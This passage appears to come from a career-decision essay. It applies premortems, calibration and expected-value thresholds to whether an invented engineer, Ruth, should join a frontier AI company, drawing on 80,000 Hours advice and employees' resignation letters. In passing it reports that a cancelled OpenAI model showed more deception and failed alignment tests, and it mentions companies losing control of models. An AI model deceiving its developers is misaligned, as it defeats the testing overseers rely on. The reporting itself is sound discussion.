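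Researchers can test this more easily with language models, because they can collect and score hundreds of a model's judgements. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated the chance that a finished piece of programming work was correct. Without further instruction, they mostly noted its good features and seldom tried to show that it was wrong. Telling them to look for bugs and ways the work could fail before giving an estimate reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model.

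The researchers also measured how well the estimates separated good work from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude's score rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and that of Google's Gemini from 0.51 to 0.57, while GPT's stayed at about 0.55. So the GPT model became much better calibrated without getting better at telling which work was sound, the pattern in the middle row of the table. The agents were also examining work that already existed, whereas a candidate who imagines a failure in 2029 has nothing to examine until she starts asking questions.

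*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that told language models to do a premortem and analyze hypothetical scenarios when forecasting real events. When the forecasts were scored against what happened, the average error was 0.004 lower than with a plain prompt over 464 comparisons, a difference well within what chance would produce. Language models are a poor stand-in for people here. They have no salary that depends on the forecast and no friends who disapprove of it, so they may lack the bias that a premortem is supposed to correct.

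A different wording might avoid pushing confidence in only one direction. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt for a forecast instead of a plan. It tells a language model to imagine that the consensus forecast has proved badly wrong, and to explain both how it could have been too high and how it could have been too low. A candidate could do the same with her own estimate. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that she will be glad to have joined, she would suppose first that 70% was far too optimistic, then that it was far too pessimistic, and explain why in each case. Her estimate could end up higher, lower or unchanged, and both halves concern the same job, unlike a pair of premortems on joining and declining.

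### Is the rebound earned?

The students in the flu trial became more confident in the plan again after they wrote their solutions, but Collins doesn't say whether their confidence returned to its starting level. This recovery may be reasonable. Suppose a student worries that people in lockdown will run out of medicine, and then thinks of a way to deliver it. If the authorities adopt her idea, the plan is better and she should trust it more. But if she only wrote "improve communication", the plan is no better and she has no good reason to trust it more.

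We can't tell from the trial which of these happened. A student who says she is confident after writing solutions could mean the original plan or the plan with her improvements, and her confidence in the two should differ. The premortem group's confidence had also fallen furthest, so it had the most room to rise again, and some of the recovery may just be the effect of the exercise wearing off. Koehler's account of explanation suggests another possibility. Thinking about how to rescue a plan means briefly assuming that it can be rescued, which should raise confidence however good the ideas are.

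One more group would help to separate these explanations. After the premortem, half of the people would write solutions and the other half would do a puzzle for the same length of time. If confidence recovered equally in both groups, writing solutions did not cause the recovery. Keysor and colleagues' experiments don't help here, because their students gave their second rating before they wrote solutions.

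For a candidate, the difference between a solution and reassurance can be worked out in rough numbers. Say she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will regret the job, and that 10 of those 30 points come from the risk that the company will keep cutting her team's testing time. Her solution is to ask for a written minimum. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the company will agree, and that if it does, the risk will halve. Before she has asked, the idea is therefore worth this much:

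0.25 × 0.5 × 10 points = 1.25 points

Her estimate should fall from 30% to a little under 29%. If she feels ten points better as soon as she has written it down, nearly all of that is reassurance. If she asks and the company agrees, a drop of five points is justified.

Other remedies depend only on her. She might decide to save six months' living costs so she can afford to resign. This plan should make her more confident too, but only as far as she expects to carry it out, and few of the video game teams made the cuts that their own lists called for.

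A candidate who finds a remedy for each problem may have talked herself back into the job without learning more about it, especially if she wanted it all along. She could guard against this by recording her confidence in the decision three times: before the premortem, after listing the reasons it might fail, and after writing the solutions. If the third figure is higher than the second, she should be able to name something that has changed besides her thinking.

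### From a password reset to a career

The students in the confidence trials had no reason to care whether the plans worked, since they had not written them and would not be paid more for believing in them. People probably lose confidence easily in a plan they first saw ten minutes ago. A candidate may have wanted to work on AI for years. Boyle and colleagues found that the surer entrepreneurs already were, the more they distorted new information. If a strong leaning also weakens the effect of a premortem, the trials overstate what it would do for her. But she knows more about her own plan than the students did about a lockdown, so she is better placed to find a real fault.

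The trials with experienced people don't close this gap. The auditors and engineers looked for problems in their own line of work, where they had seen similar plans succeed and fail. A candidate's knowledge of machine learning won't help her much in predicting how she will behave when a manager asks her to drop an objection.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. In the password trial, students gave both ratings in a single procedure, while a candidate may have to live with her decision for years. Dickinson suggests repeating the exercise halfway through a project, which he calls a midmortem. He bases this on Gersick's 1988 study of eight task forces, which settled into habits at their first meeting and became open to changing them only around the midpoint. His evidence for the midmortem itself is feedback from 14 executive MBA students. A job has no midpoint, so an employee would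 have to choose a date for herself.

Researchers could test premortems on real job offers by recruiting a few hundred people who had offers, asking each for the probability that she would be glad after a year to have accepted, and having a random half do a premortem before answering. A year later they would compare the two groups' Brier scores. But a premortem might persuade some people to refuse, and nobody would learn whether they would have been glad to accept. If those people had the worst offers, the premortem group would seem to have done well simply because its doubtful cases had dropped out. The researchers would have to ask everyone, including those who refused, how satisfied they were with their choice, and that would measure only satisfaction.

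This wouldn't be enough for a candidate who is worried about the effects of AI. She might be happy at a company and still help it do something she thinks is dangerous. The students in the password trial at least knew roughly what it meant for their plan to succeed. A candidate has to decide which outcome she is predicting before she can be well calibrated about a job, or even run a premortem on one.

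## What would count as failure after joining a frontier AI company?

"It turned out badly" could describe a job that made the candidate miserable, one she loved while her work did harm, or one in which she did some good during a decade when AI did a great deal of damage. If she runs a premortem without choosing among these, she will collect reasons for several different failures and won't know what her list is evidence of.

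### What she did and how the world went

A candidate who worries about the effects of AI needs to separate what her choice did from how things went in general. The two can come apart in either direction:

| | The world went well | The world went badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her choice helped | She found a dangerous fault before a release and the company fixed it. Governments and companies kept AI under control. | She found the same fault and the company fixed it, but a rival released a system with a worse one. |
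| Her choice harmed | She made training cheaper, so a model came out a month early and fraudsters used it before the banks were ready. Otherwise AI did far more good than damage. | She made training cheaper, and the company lost control of a model that its safety staff had needed another month to test. |

Only the rows test her decision, because the columns depend on thousands of colleagues, rival companies and governments, who would have done nearly all the same things without her.

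A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the columns reveal about the rows. Suppose she has no idea whether joining would help or harm, and gives each a 50% chance. If she helps, the chance of a disaster is 19.9%, and if she harms, it is 20.1%, which is already a lot of influence for one employee. Then a disaster happens. The chance that she did harm is now:

20.1 / (20.1 + 19.9) = 50.25%

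Someone who joins a frontier AI company would learn almost nothing about her own choice from an AI catastrophe, and even less from a decade without one. So a premortem that begins "it is 2029 and AI has caused a catastrophe" will produce reasons why AI is dangerous, most of which would apply equally if she had chosen another career. She should begin with "it is 2029 and my joining made things worse".

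Whether joining made things worse depends on what would have happened had she chosen otherwise. If her safety work at the company is worth 10 on some scale, and the person who would otherwise have had the post would have managed 7, she adds 3 by joining. If she would have added 5 at a nonprofit, after the same allowance for whoever else it would have hired, joining left the world 2 worse off, even though she spent years doing useful work. On this definition, joining failed if its overall effects were worse than those of her best alternative, so she belongs in the bottom row. She can run a separate premortem on her own happiness.

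### Bad luck, bad decisions and wrongs

A choice that did harm may still have been a good decision, since even a well-calibrated person expects some of her choices to go badly. Suppose the head of the team she would join tells her that its tests can block a release, and shows her two releases they did block. A year after she joins, a new chief executive takes that power away. The outcome is bad, but she could not have foreseen it. If instead the team had never blocked a release and she had joined without asking, her decision would have been bad even if every release turned out to be safe. When she imagines a failure, she should therefore ask whether she could have learned of its cause before accepting the job.

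Some people object to the work because of the risk it imposes, whatever its results. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a research leader who is still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the fear inside the company, and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who believes that nobody may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it will object from the first day, and will have no reason to withdraw the objection if 2029 arrives without a catastrophe.

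A premortem is badly suited to finding a wrong of this kind, because it works back from a future event. The candidate has to settle the moral question separately, and agreeing about the danger won't settle it. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, also agreed with Coxon about the risk, but he stays because he hopes his research will reduce it.

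In its 2023 advice on jobs at frontier AI companies, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked whether a seriously harmful job might be impermissible even if it does good on balance, and was unsure how that applied to jobs that make AI more capable. In the current version, it notes that some people think such work is never acceptable while nobody has a plan for making AI safe. It also sees a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it anyway.

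### The case for joining

That current version is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024). The organisation's verdict is "it's complicated". It thinks some people's most useful job will be at one of these companies, but that other jobs there may be extremely harmful.

The main argument for joining is access. A safety researcher inside a company may get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than she could outside, and someone who writes safety procedures can talk to the people who will have to follow them. 80,000 Hours thinks jobs in safety research, information security and some kinds of policy can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. The company itself might also do good. In the summer of 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which ties safety measures to what its models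 can do, and 80,000 Hours thinks this prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write something similar within a year. Employees also learn a great deal, and they can act as part of a company's conscience, though 80,000 Hours calls this a bonus and not a reason to join.

People often defend harmful work by saying that someone else would do the job anyway. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this replaceability argument strong. A company that offers a candidate a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next person on its list, which is bad if the work is harmful, and high salaries suggest that these companies are short of good people. This objection should apply to safety jobs too. If the company is short of people who can test models, she adds more by joining than the difference between her and the runner-up.

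80,000 Hours has become warier of roles at frontier AI companies. Its 2023 summary said "many" of these roles had a high potential to reduce risk, and the current one says "some". In a note on the update in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Arden Koehler (2024) explained that events in the intervening year had made the organisation more concerned. (This is not the Koehler who studied explanation and confidence.) The review also discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. A candidate with an offer from Anthropic should know this, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

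### Ways the choice could fail

80,000 Hours thinks the main reason not to join a frontier AI company is that doing so might speed up capabilities. It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies do this, including those in sales and recruitment, and that this leaves everyone less time to make AI safe. Safety research can also speed up capabilities. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk on balance.

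It also ranks types of work by how much they speed up AI progress, with building larger models near the top and adapting finished ones lower down. A candidate shouldn't rely much on that ranking, because it predates the models that get much of their reasoning ability from training after pretraining.

Shaya Zarkesh did that later kind of training at Anthropic, teaching models to operate computers, and then led a research infrastructure team before leaving in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), the most recent of the departing employees' accounts, he argues that the company significantly accelerated the race. He thinks it pushed the frontier forward and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same, while Chinese developers progressed faster by training on its models' outputs. He also credits Anthropic with publishing safety research and raising awareness of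 the risks. His claim about acceleration is hard to test because nobody can observe the last five years without Anthropic. OpenAI might have moved more slowly with one fewer rival, or it might have hired the same people.

Going faster could also sometimes reduce risk. If companies hold back now while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, progress may come in a more dangerous rush later. And a careful company that stays ahead may keep less careful ones out. 80,000 Hours takes both arguments seriously, but still considers it a reasonable rule to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI progress.

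Her work might also lend the company credibility it doesn't deserve. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned in the autumn of 2026, saying the company wasn't taking the care he believed was needed. If he is right, some readers of those reports were probably more reassured than they should have been. But a report can also warn people. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks any attentive reader of Robinson's report on GPT-6 Astra would have found plenty to be alarmed about. Whether such a job does harm may depend on whether the author can publish bad news and whether anybody acts on it.

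She could lose the freedom to say what she knows. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or acknowledging that the agreements existed. The company stopped after a public outcry. In the autumn of 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the same blogger's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that there had been a further breach of trust, while the researchers believe they were dismissed for speaking up about safety. Korbak had earlier written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

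Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI has denied that it fires people for raising concerns. The researchers told its board that their dismissal was terrible for those who remain, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report. They may be right whatever the reason they were fired, since colleagues who don't know exactly what was forbidden will probably avoid anything close to it. But Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon in public while working for the company he had just left.

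Her views could shift for bad reasons without her noticing. A shift alone isn't a failure, since colleagues may also persuade her with good arguments. The 2023 version of the 80,000 Hours advice warned that you might change your mind without ever meeting an argument that you would accept today. Zarkesh describes something similar at Anthropic, where he says people justify going faster partly by arguing that they can't trust their rivals, so thinking better of a rival makes your own work harder to defend. He had doubts while he was there but didn't see how far his reasoning had served his own comfort until he had left.

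He then had hundreds of conversations over three months with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and became more convinced of his doubts. He takes this as a sign that he had been biased before. He may be right, but a new social circle can also change a person's mind for bad reasons, and his circle changed both when he joined the company and when he left.

High pay has led to failure if it keeps her at the company after she concludes that she should leave. 80,000 Hours says this has happened to some people but names nobody, and someone who stays for the money is unlikely to announce it. Coxon is the best-documented example of the opposite. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and he criticised both companies. His motives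 are therefore easier to trust, although giving up money doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Leaving may also have been easier after four months than it would have been after four years. The 2023 advice suggested saving enough to live on for six to twelve months.

Finally, she might have done more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours lists alternatives that include the UK AI Security Institute, university groups, and nonprofits such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The loss is greatest if she joined for access and didn't get it. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which was working out how to control AI systems much more able than people. In spring 2024 several senior members left, reportedly because the team had not received that computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Outsiders can sometimes get access too. METR and Redwood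 Research, another nonprofit, investigated a serious security incident at OpenAI in 2026. But one commentator quoted by thezvi says the three researchers OpenAI dismissed were central to that investigation, so the outsiders may have needed help from insiders.

### What people who left have said

Departing employees' accounts are a useful check on this list, because their authors had no reason to follow it.

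| Who left, and when | Their work | What they thought was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led the superalignment team | Safety had lost out to products, and his team struggled to get computing power. |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Led research on safeguards | It was hard to let values govern actions, for him as well as for the organisation. |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic, summer 2026 | Trained models, then led an infrastructure team | The company had sped up the race, and he had been slow to see his own bias. |
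| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model | Both companies he had worked for were racing, and the race would force them to cut corners. |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports | The culture was too optimistic and too hurried. |

Most of the letter writers blame the company. Only Sharma and Zarkesh dwell on their own part, and only Zarkesh says that work he had been proud of may have made the world worse. The others may have been right about their employers, but the pattern resembles what Gandhi and colleagues found when people imagined their own failures. A candidate who takes her reasons from resignation letters will probably list things that other people did.

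Leike's case also shows that whether the job counts as a failure depends heavily on the alternative she compares it with. He joined Anthropic later the same month to continue similar research, so he evidently objected to the company he had left rather than to the whole industry. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but concluded that neither was acting responsibly.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he resigned over what he expected the pressure to do later. An employee can therefore decide that joining was a mistake before any of the failures she listed has happened. According to thezvi, Robinson was much less concerned about human extinction than Coxon was, and his objections were to ordinary carelessness. A premortem that covers only extinction would miss his reason for leaving.

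Zarkesh's letter suggests another kind of failure. He thinks Anthropic's hostile view of its rivals and of China has hampered cooperation on slowing down. Coxon made a similar remark about what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia". An employee could do careful safety work for years and still help her company stay ahead while it resists an agreement that would have done more good than her research. She would not be able to tell this from her team's results.

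### The accounts nobody writes

These five people can't tell her how often the choice fails. Two companies could each have 1,000 employees, with 300 at one and 30 at the other who would say that joining was a mistake. If ten of those people at each company published an account, she would read ten accounts of regret from each and couldn't tell which company had more of it. Contented employees rarely write about their contentment, and journalists rarely report it when they do.

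Some people with complaints don't write about them. Under OpenAI's old terms, a former employee who had signed the agreement could not mention it, so outsiders could not tell her silence from contentment. Others leave for reasons that have little to do with safety. VKTR reported that around the time Sharma resigned, two of his colleagues left Anthropic to start something new, and a former Anthropic safety researcher joined OpenAI. Sharma said he was proud of his work and wanted to study poetry, according to Global News, though headlines about his departure focused on his warning that the "world is in peril".

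The people who stay are a skewed sample too. 80,000 Hours points out that most employees who praise the company's work are being honest, but the company has selected them for believing in its decisions. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, which could mean they are happy there, stay for the pay, or have changed their views. People who publicly explain why they are joining, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did before he went to Anthropic, do not yet know how it will go. Combining praise from people who stayed with regrets from people who left does not produce a fair sample, because nobody knows how skewed each group is.

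Current employees who criticise their own company deserve more attention, since they are neither defending a decision to leave nor repeating the company's case. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that people had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon, but that the public agreement of senior staff who remained was new. Even so, Marks and Hubinger can only tell her why they stay, not how many of their colleagues would agree.

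Letters of regret are better used to identify possible causes of failure. If one person reports that her team lost its computing power, a candidate can ask the hiring team about that specific risk.

### Events that could go into the story

A candidate imagining how joining might fail could draw on several events from 2026, because employees had to respond to them at the time. The events bear on whether insiders have any influence, which much of the case for joining depends on, but all of them are hard to interpret.

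In February, Anthropic removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) still mentioned the removal when Coxon resigned seven months later. The removal most obviously suggests that a company full of people who worry about AI could not keep its own promise, and that one more such person would make little difference. Another possibility is that some of those people wanted the change. If they did, insiders had influence and used it to remove the pledge. Zarkesh says that anyone who trusts Anthropic more than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, even if that weakens its safety principles somewhat. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic later delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, even without the pledge.

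OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a series of security incidents, and cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had shown more deception and done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its makers intend. For a safety researcher who designed or ran those tests, having the company cancel a launch because of them is close to the best outcome to hope for. A sceptic would say that OpenAI acted only after the incidents had embarrassed it, and that it released a sister model the next day. Robinson, who knew the process well, left at about the same time. OpenAI answered his criticism by pointing to its pauses and its practice of delaying models when it needs to go more slowly, according to Mint's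 *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to pace the development of AI. Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it, and guessed that this was 8–10% of everyone at frontier companies. If so, at least nine in ten did not sign. Some of them will have disagreed with the letter, but others may not have seen it or may have feared for their jobs. Nearly 1,400 signers is still a large group, and the heads of several companies called for a slowdown in the same month as Coxon's resignation. But the signers appealed to the government, which they might not have needed to do if they thought they could get their own employers to slow down.

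Leaving can also be a form of influence. Public concern about AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's post, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026), and calls for a slowdown from company heads raised it further. More than 100 million people saw the post, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). They probably wouldn't have read it if he had never worked at either company, so joining made his protest possible. But a candidate shouldn't count on her own resignation having the same effect. Three weeks after Coxon's post, Robinson opened his own essay by admitting that resigning from OpenAI had become something of a cliché.

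She could learn more about insiders' influence by asking people at the company for an example of a decision that staff objections changed before outsiders knew about the problem. Bad publicity would be unlikely to explain such a change. If nobody can give her an example, that is weaker evidence against insiders' influence, because companies keep many such arguments confidential.

In her story, she could give one of these events two different outcomes. Suppose her company drops a pledge that was one of her reasons for joining. In one version, she objects, her manager raises the objection with senior leaders, and the company keeps part of the pledge. In the other, she hears the arguments for dropping it, finds them better than she expected, and says nothing. The second version is a failure only if the arguments were bad, so she has to decide how she would judge them.

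## How is a premortem on a frontier AI job carried out?

The career advisers at 80,000 Hours suggest premortems to people choosing between jobs. Their *How to make tough career decisions* tells readers to imagine that they took an option, failed, and regret it two years later. It then tells them to imagine that the same option went much better than they expected, an exercise it calls a pre-party. *How to make career decisions*, a newer chapter of the 80,000 Hours career guide, offers both exercises as an optional step for each job on a shortlist. The aim is to make readers consider more than the typical outcome.

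That is too general for someone whose main worry is that her work might harm other people. But she can combine it with Klein's steps, the rule for rewriting reasons that blame outside causes, and 80,000 Hours' separate advice to list the signs that would tell you that you are on the wrong path. The result looks like this:

1. Write down the plan, and the probability that it will turn out better than the alternative.
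2. Choose a date and state, as a fact, that by then the choice has done harm.
3. Write down the reasons, alone.
4. Add a sentence about your own conduct to each reason that blames something else.
5. Sort the reasons into those you can fix before signing, those you could only watch for, and those you could neither fix nor see.
6. Turn the ones you could watch for into leave conditions, with dates and a named person who will check them.
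7. Write down the probability again.

The person then does the same for turning the offer down. Researchers have tested some parts of this procedure, but nobody has tested the whole. In the worked example that follows, Ruth, her two job offers and all her numbers are also invented. Someone else could follow the same steps and reach the opposite decision.

### The plan and a first figure

Ruth, a machine-learning engineer, applied to the safety team at a frontier AI company, but a recruiter suggested a post on a team that trains its models instead. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies doing this to people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing risk. The company has now offered her the training post, and a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour has offered her a research job at a third of the pay. She has three weeks to answer.

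She plans to start in January 2027, learn how the company trains its models, and move to its safety team within eighteen months. She is 80% sure that joining will do more good than taking the nonprofit job. She reached that figure by estimating a 75% chance of getting the move and then judging each outcome separately. If she gets it, she is 90% sure that joining will have been the better choice, because having built models will make her better at testing them. If she doesn't, she is 50% sure.

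0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

Someone who can't break her figure down like this can still do a premortem, but she will have trouble saying afterwards which part of her confidence has changed. Breaking it down can also expose a mistake. If Ruth had given herself only a 40% chance of getting the move, the same calculation would have given 66%, and her initial 80% would have been inconsistent with her own estimates.

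Before going further, she also writes down her guess that a bad outcome would be twice as bad as a good one would be good. She will need this number later, and if she waits until she knows how it affects the answer, she will be tempted to pick one that gives the answer she wants.

### The failure and its reasons

At the top of a page, Ruth writes: "It is January 2029. I joined the company, and the world is worse off than if I had taken the nonprofit job. Why?"

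The date is two years after she would start, the interval 80,000 Hours suggests. In an example from McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a technology company planning an analytics system for an aviation programme looked six months ahead. That suits a software project, but after six months Ruth might barely have finished her first piece of work. If she looked ten years ahead, she would struggle to identify anything that depended on her.

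McDermott (2023) gives participants two minutes to write, and asks them to be more specific than "budget, time, or management". Ruth has nobody else's list to add to her own, so she takes twenty minutes, and another ten the next day. She crosses out "AI turned out to be more dangerous than anyone thought", since that would have been just as true had she declined. She also crosses out a story in which spies recruit her flatmate. The procedure in Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, which the two had used on American defence strategies, includes a step that Klein's lacks, in which participants judge which of the failures are at all likely before they suggest changes. Five reasons survive:

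| Reason as first written | Sentence she adds | Type | What she does about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company never moved me to its safety team. | I asked once, and I accepted "after the next launch" as an answer. | Could watch for | Sets a leave condition |
| It released a model that its own policy said was not ready. | I had helped to train the model, and I went to the launch party. | Could watch for | Sets a leave condition |
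| My contract stopped me from warning anybody. | I signed it without showing it to a lawyer. | Can fix | Pays a lawyer to read it this week |
| I stayed for the money. | (The reason is already about her.) | Can fix, in part | Saves nine months' living costs and doesn't take on a bigger mortgage |
| Rivals copied my team's training method, and everybody's models improved faster. | I worked on the method for a year and never asked what else it would speed up. | Neither | Counts it in her estimate of the harm |

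McDermott ends her sessions by having people answer "What can I do to reduce chance of a fiasco?", and she says they also leave with early warning signs to look out for. The answers correspond to the reasons Ruth can fix, and the warning signs to the reasons she can watch for. A project team has less need of a place for reasons it can neither fix nor watch for, because it is probably going ahead anyway. Ruth needs one because she can still turn down the job.

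80,000 Hours worries most about the reason involving rivals. It advises against taking jobs that mainly make models more powerful unless you trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. Ruth can't prevent rivals from copying her team, and she would never see the harm. If she worked only on the reasons she could do something about, she would get a lawyer's opinion, build up savings and believe she had dealt with the risks, without having reduced the biggest one.

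### Leave conditions

A leave condition is an observable event, chosen in advance, that obliges a person to reconsider her job or resign. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a doctoral student, who could commit to rethinking an academic career if she has not published in a top journal by the end of her PhD, because academics need such papers. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* also suggests scheduling a review for when important information will next become available. For Ruth, that is the date by which she expects to have moved.

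| Event | When she checks | What she must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She has not moved to a team whose main job is safety, and has no written date for moving. | 1 July 2028 | Resign by 1 October 2028. |
| The company releases a model although its published safety policy, applied to its own published test results, required it to wait. | Every three months | Decide within two weeks whether to stay, and write down why. |
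| The company gives her a role that she did not agree to when she joined. | When it happens | Do a new premortem before accepting the role. |

"The company becomes reckless" would be useless as a leave condition because Ruth would have to judge recklessness herself, after her colleagues and pay had influenced her judgement. The event also has to be more likely if joining was a mistake. "The company releases a more powerful model" doesn't qualify, because that will almost certainly happen either way. Not getting the move is a better test because, by her own figures, it would leave her only 50% sure that joining had been right, whereas getting it would make her 90% sure.

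Only the first condition obliges her to resign. A release that seems to break the company's policy might have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty test, and if she had promised to resign over it, she would probably look for a way out. A promise to think again and write down the result is easier to keep, but she could keep it without changing anything, so she can't rely on it alone.

The person who checks should not work for the company. 80,000 Hours warns against a situation where everyone you talk to depends on the company's success for their income. Ruth asks Joan, a friend who keeps accounts for a hospital. Joan knows little about AI, but she can put the dates in her calendar, ring Ruth on each one, and read out the condition as Ruth originally worded it. Someone from an AI safety group would be better at judging whether a release had broken the company's policy, but might have strong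 views on whether Ruth should work there at all.

Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check. Ruth can't tell Joan the results of an unpublished test without risking her job, so her conditions rely on public documents or facts about her own position, such as which team she is on. These conditions miss a good deal, because employees often learn of problems long before the public does. For those problems, Ruth could write a private condition and have Joan ask only whether it has been met.

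Ruth also has to be able to leave. 80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* recommends making a "Plan Z" for what you will do if everything goes wrong, such as living on savings or moving in with family, and checking whether you could tolerate it. If Ruth couldn't tolerate hers, she would find a good excuse to stay when the date in July 2028 came.

### The second figure

When Ruth puts her pen down, she feels about 55% sure. Some of that drop is probably the explanation effect, so she writes the figure down but doesn't use it. Instead she asks the company how many people have requested a move from training to safety in the past two years, and how many got one. Eight asked, and three moved. She replaces her guess of 75% with three in eight, which is 37.5%:

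0.375 × 90% + 0.625 × 50% = 65%

Her confidence has fallen by 15 points, and she can say what caused it. Whether this should change her decision depends on how much she stands to gain or lose. Call B the benefit if joining goes well, and H the harm if it goes badly, both measured against taking the nonprofit job. If p is the probability that it goes well, joining is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

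which is the same as

p > H / (B + H)

Ruth guessed that the harm would be twice the benefit (H = 2B), so the threshold is about 67%. The premortem lowered her confidence from 80%, where she should join, to 65%, where she should decline. If B is 10 and H is 20, the expected value of joining fell from 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 20 = −0.5. If she had thought the harm and the benefit were equal, the threshold would have been 50%, and 65% would still have been enough to join.

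| Harm compared with benefit | Threshold | At 80% | At 65% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half as large | 33% | Join | Join |
| Equal | 50% | Join | Join |
| Twice as large | 67% | Join | Decline |
| Four times as large | 80% | Toss-up | Decline |
| Five times as large | 83% | Decline | Decline |

A fall from 80% to 65% reverses Ruth's decision only if the harm is between about 1.9 and 4 times the benefit. Outside that range, she would have made the same decision without the premortem, which is a reason to work out the threshold first. Someone who thinks the harm would be ten times the benefit needs to be 91% sure before joining, so if she starts at 80%, she can decline without a premortem.

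Ruth's answer also depends on very little evidence. If one more of those eight people had moved, she would be 70% sure, which is above her threshold.

### How much do B and H rest on?

Ruth has little basis for estimating H. She would have to know how much sooner the company's next model will arrive because she is there. If the fifty people on her team together bring it forward by two months, her share is a little over a day. She would then have to know how much harm it does to give the world one day less to prepare, and nobody can tell her that. The harm could be almost nothing, or it could be large if the lost day would have been spent on final checks of a dangerous system.

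One anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argues that a single person does very little harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only about a 6,000th to the field, while what she learns could make her far more useful to safety later. On that view, H is small next to B, and Ruth should join even if she is not very confident. But most of those authors were not training the most powerful models. Far fewer people do that work, so her share of it would be larger. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

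The formula allows for only two outcomes, but a job can turn out in many ways. *How to make tough career decisions* suggests imagining the best 5% of outcomes, the worst 5% and the most likely one, and weighting each by its probability. It expects the best case to dominate the sum, but for a job at a frontier AI company the worst case could dominate just as easily. Suppose Ruth is 65% sure of a benefit of 10, with a 34% chance of a harm of 10 and a 1% chance of a harm of 1,000. Joining is now worth 6.5 − 3.4 − 10 = −6.9, which is negative only because of the 1% chance. If she assigned that 1% to an extreme benefit instead, perhaps because she might be the person who spots the fatal flaw, it would push the total strongly upward. She has no good way to estimate the chance of either extreme.

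The leave conditions also affect H, because someone who resigns in 2028 does harm for less time than someone who stays for ten years. If Ruth thought her conditions would halve the harm, H would drop from 2B to B, the threshold would fall from 67% to 50%, and she could accept the job at 65% after all. That would be reasonable if she really would resign. But a person who wanted the job would be inclined to believe she would, and the case for joining would then depend entirely on her keeping a promise made two years earlier.

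Ruth's arithmetic can't settle whether she should join, but it can help her see what she and friends who would choose differently disagree about. A friend who accepts the 65% and still thinks she should join must think the harm would be less than 1.9 times the benefit, and they can argue about that. If a friend thinks it is wrong to impose this kind of risk on anyone, no value of H can represent that objection, and they should argue about that instead.

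### The same exercise on declining

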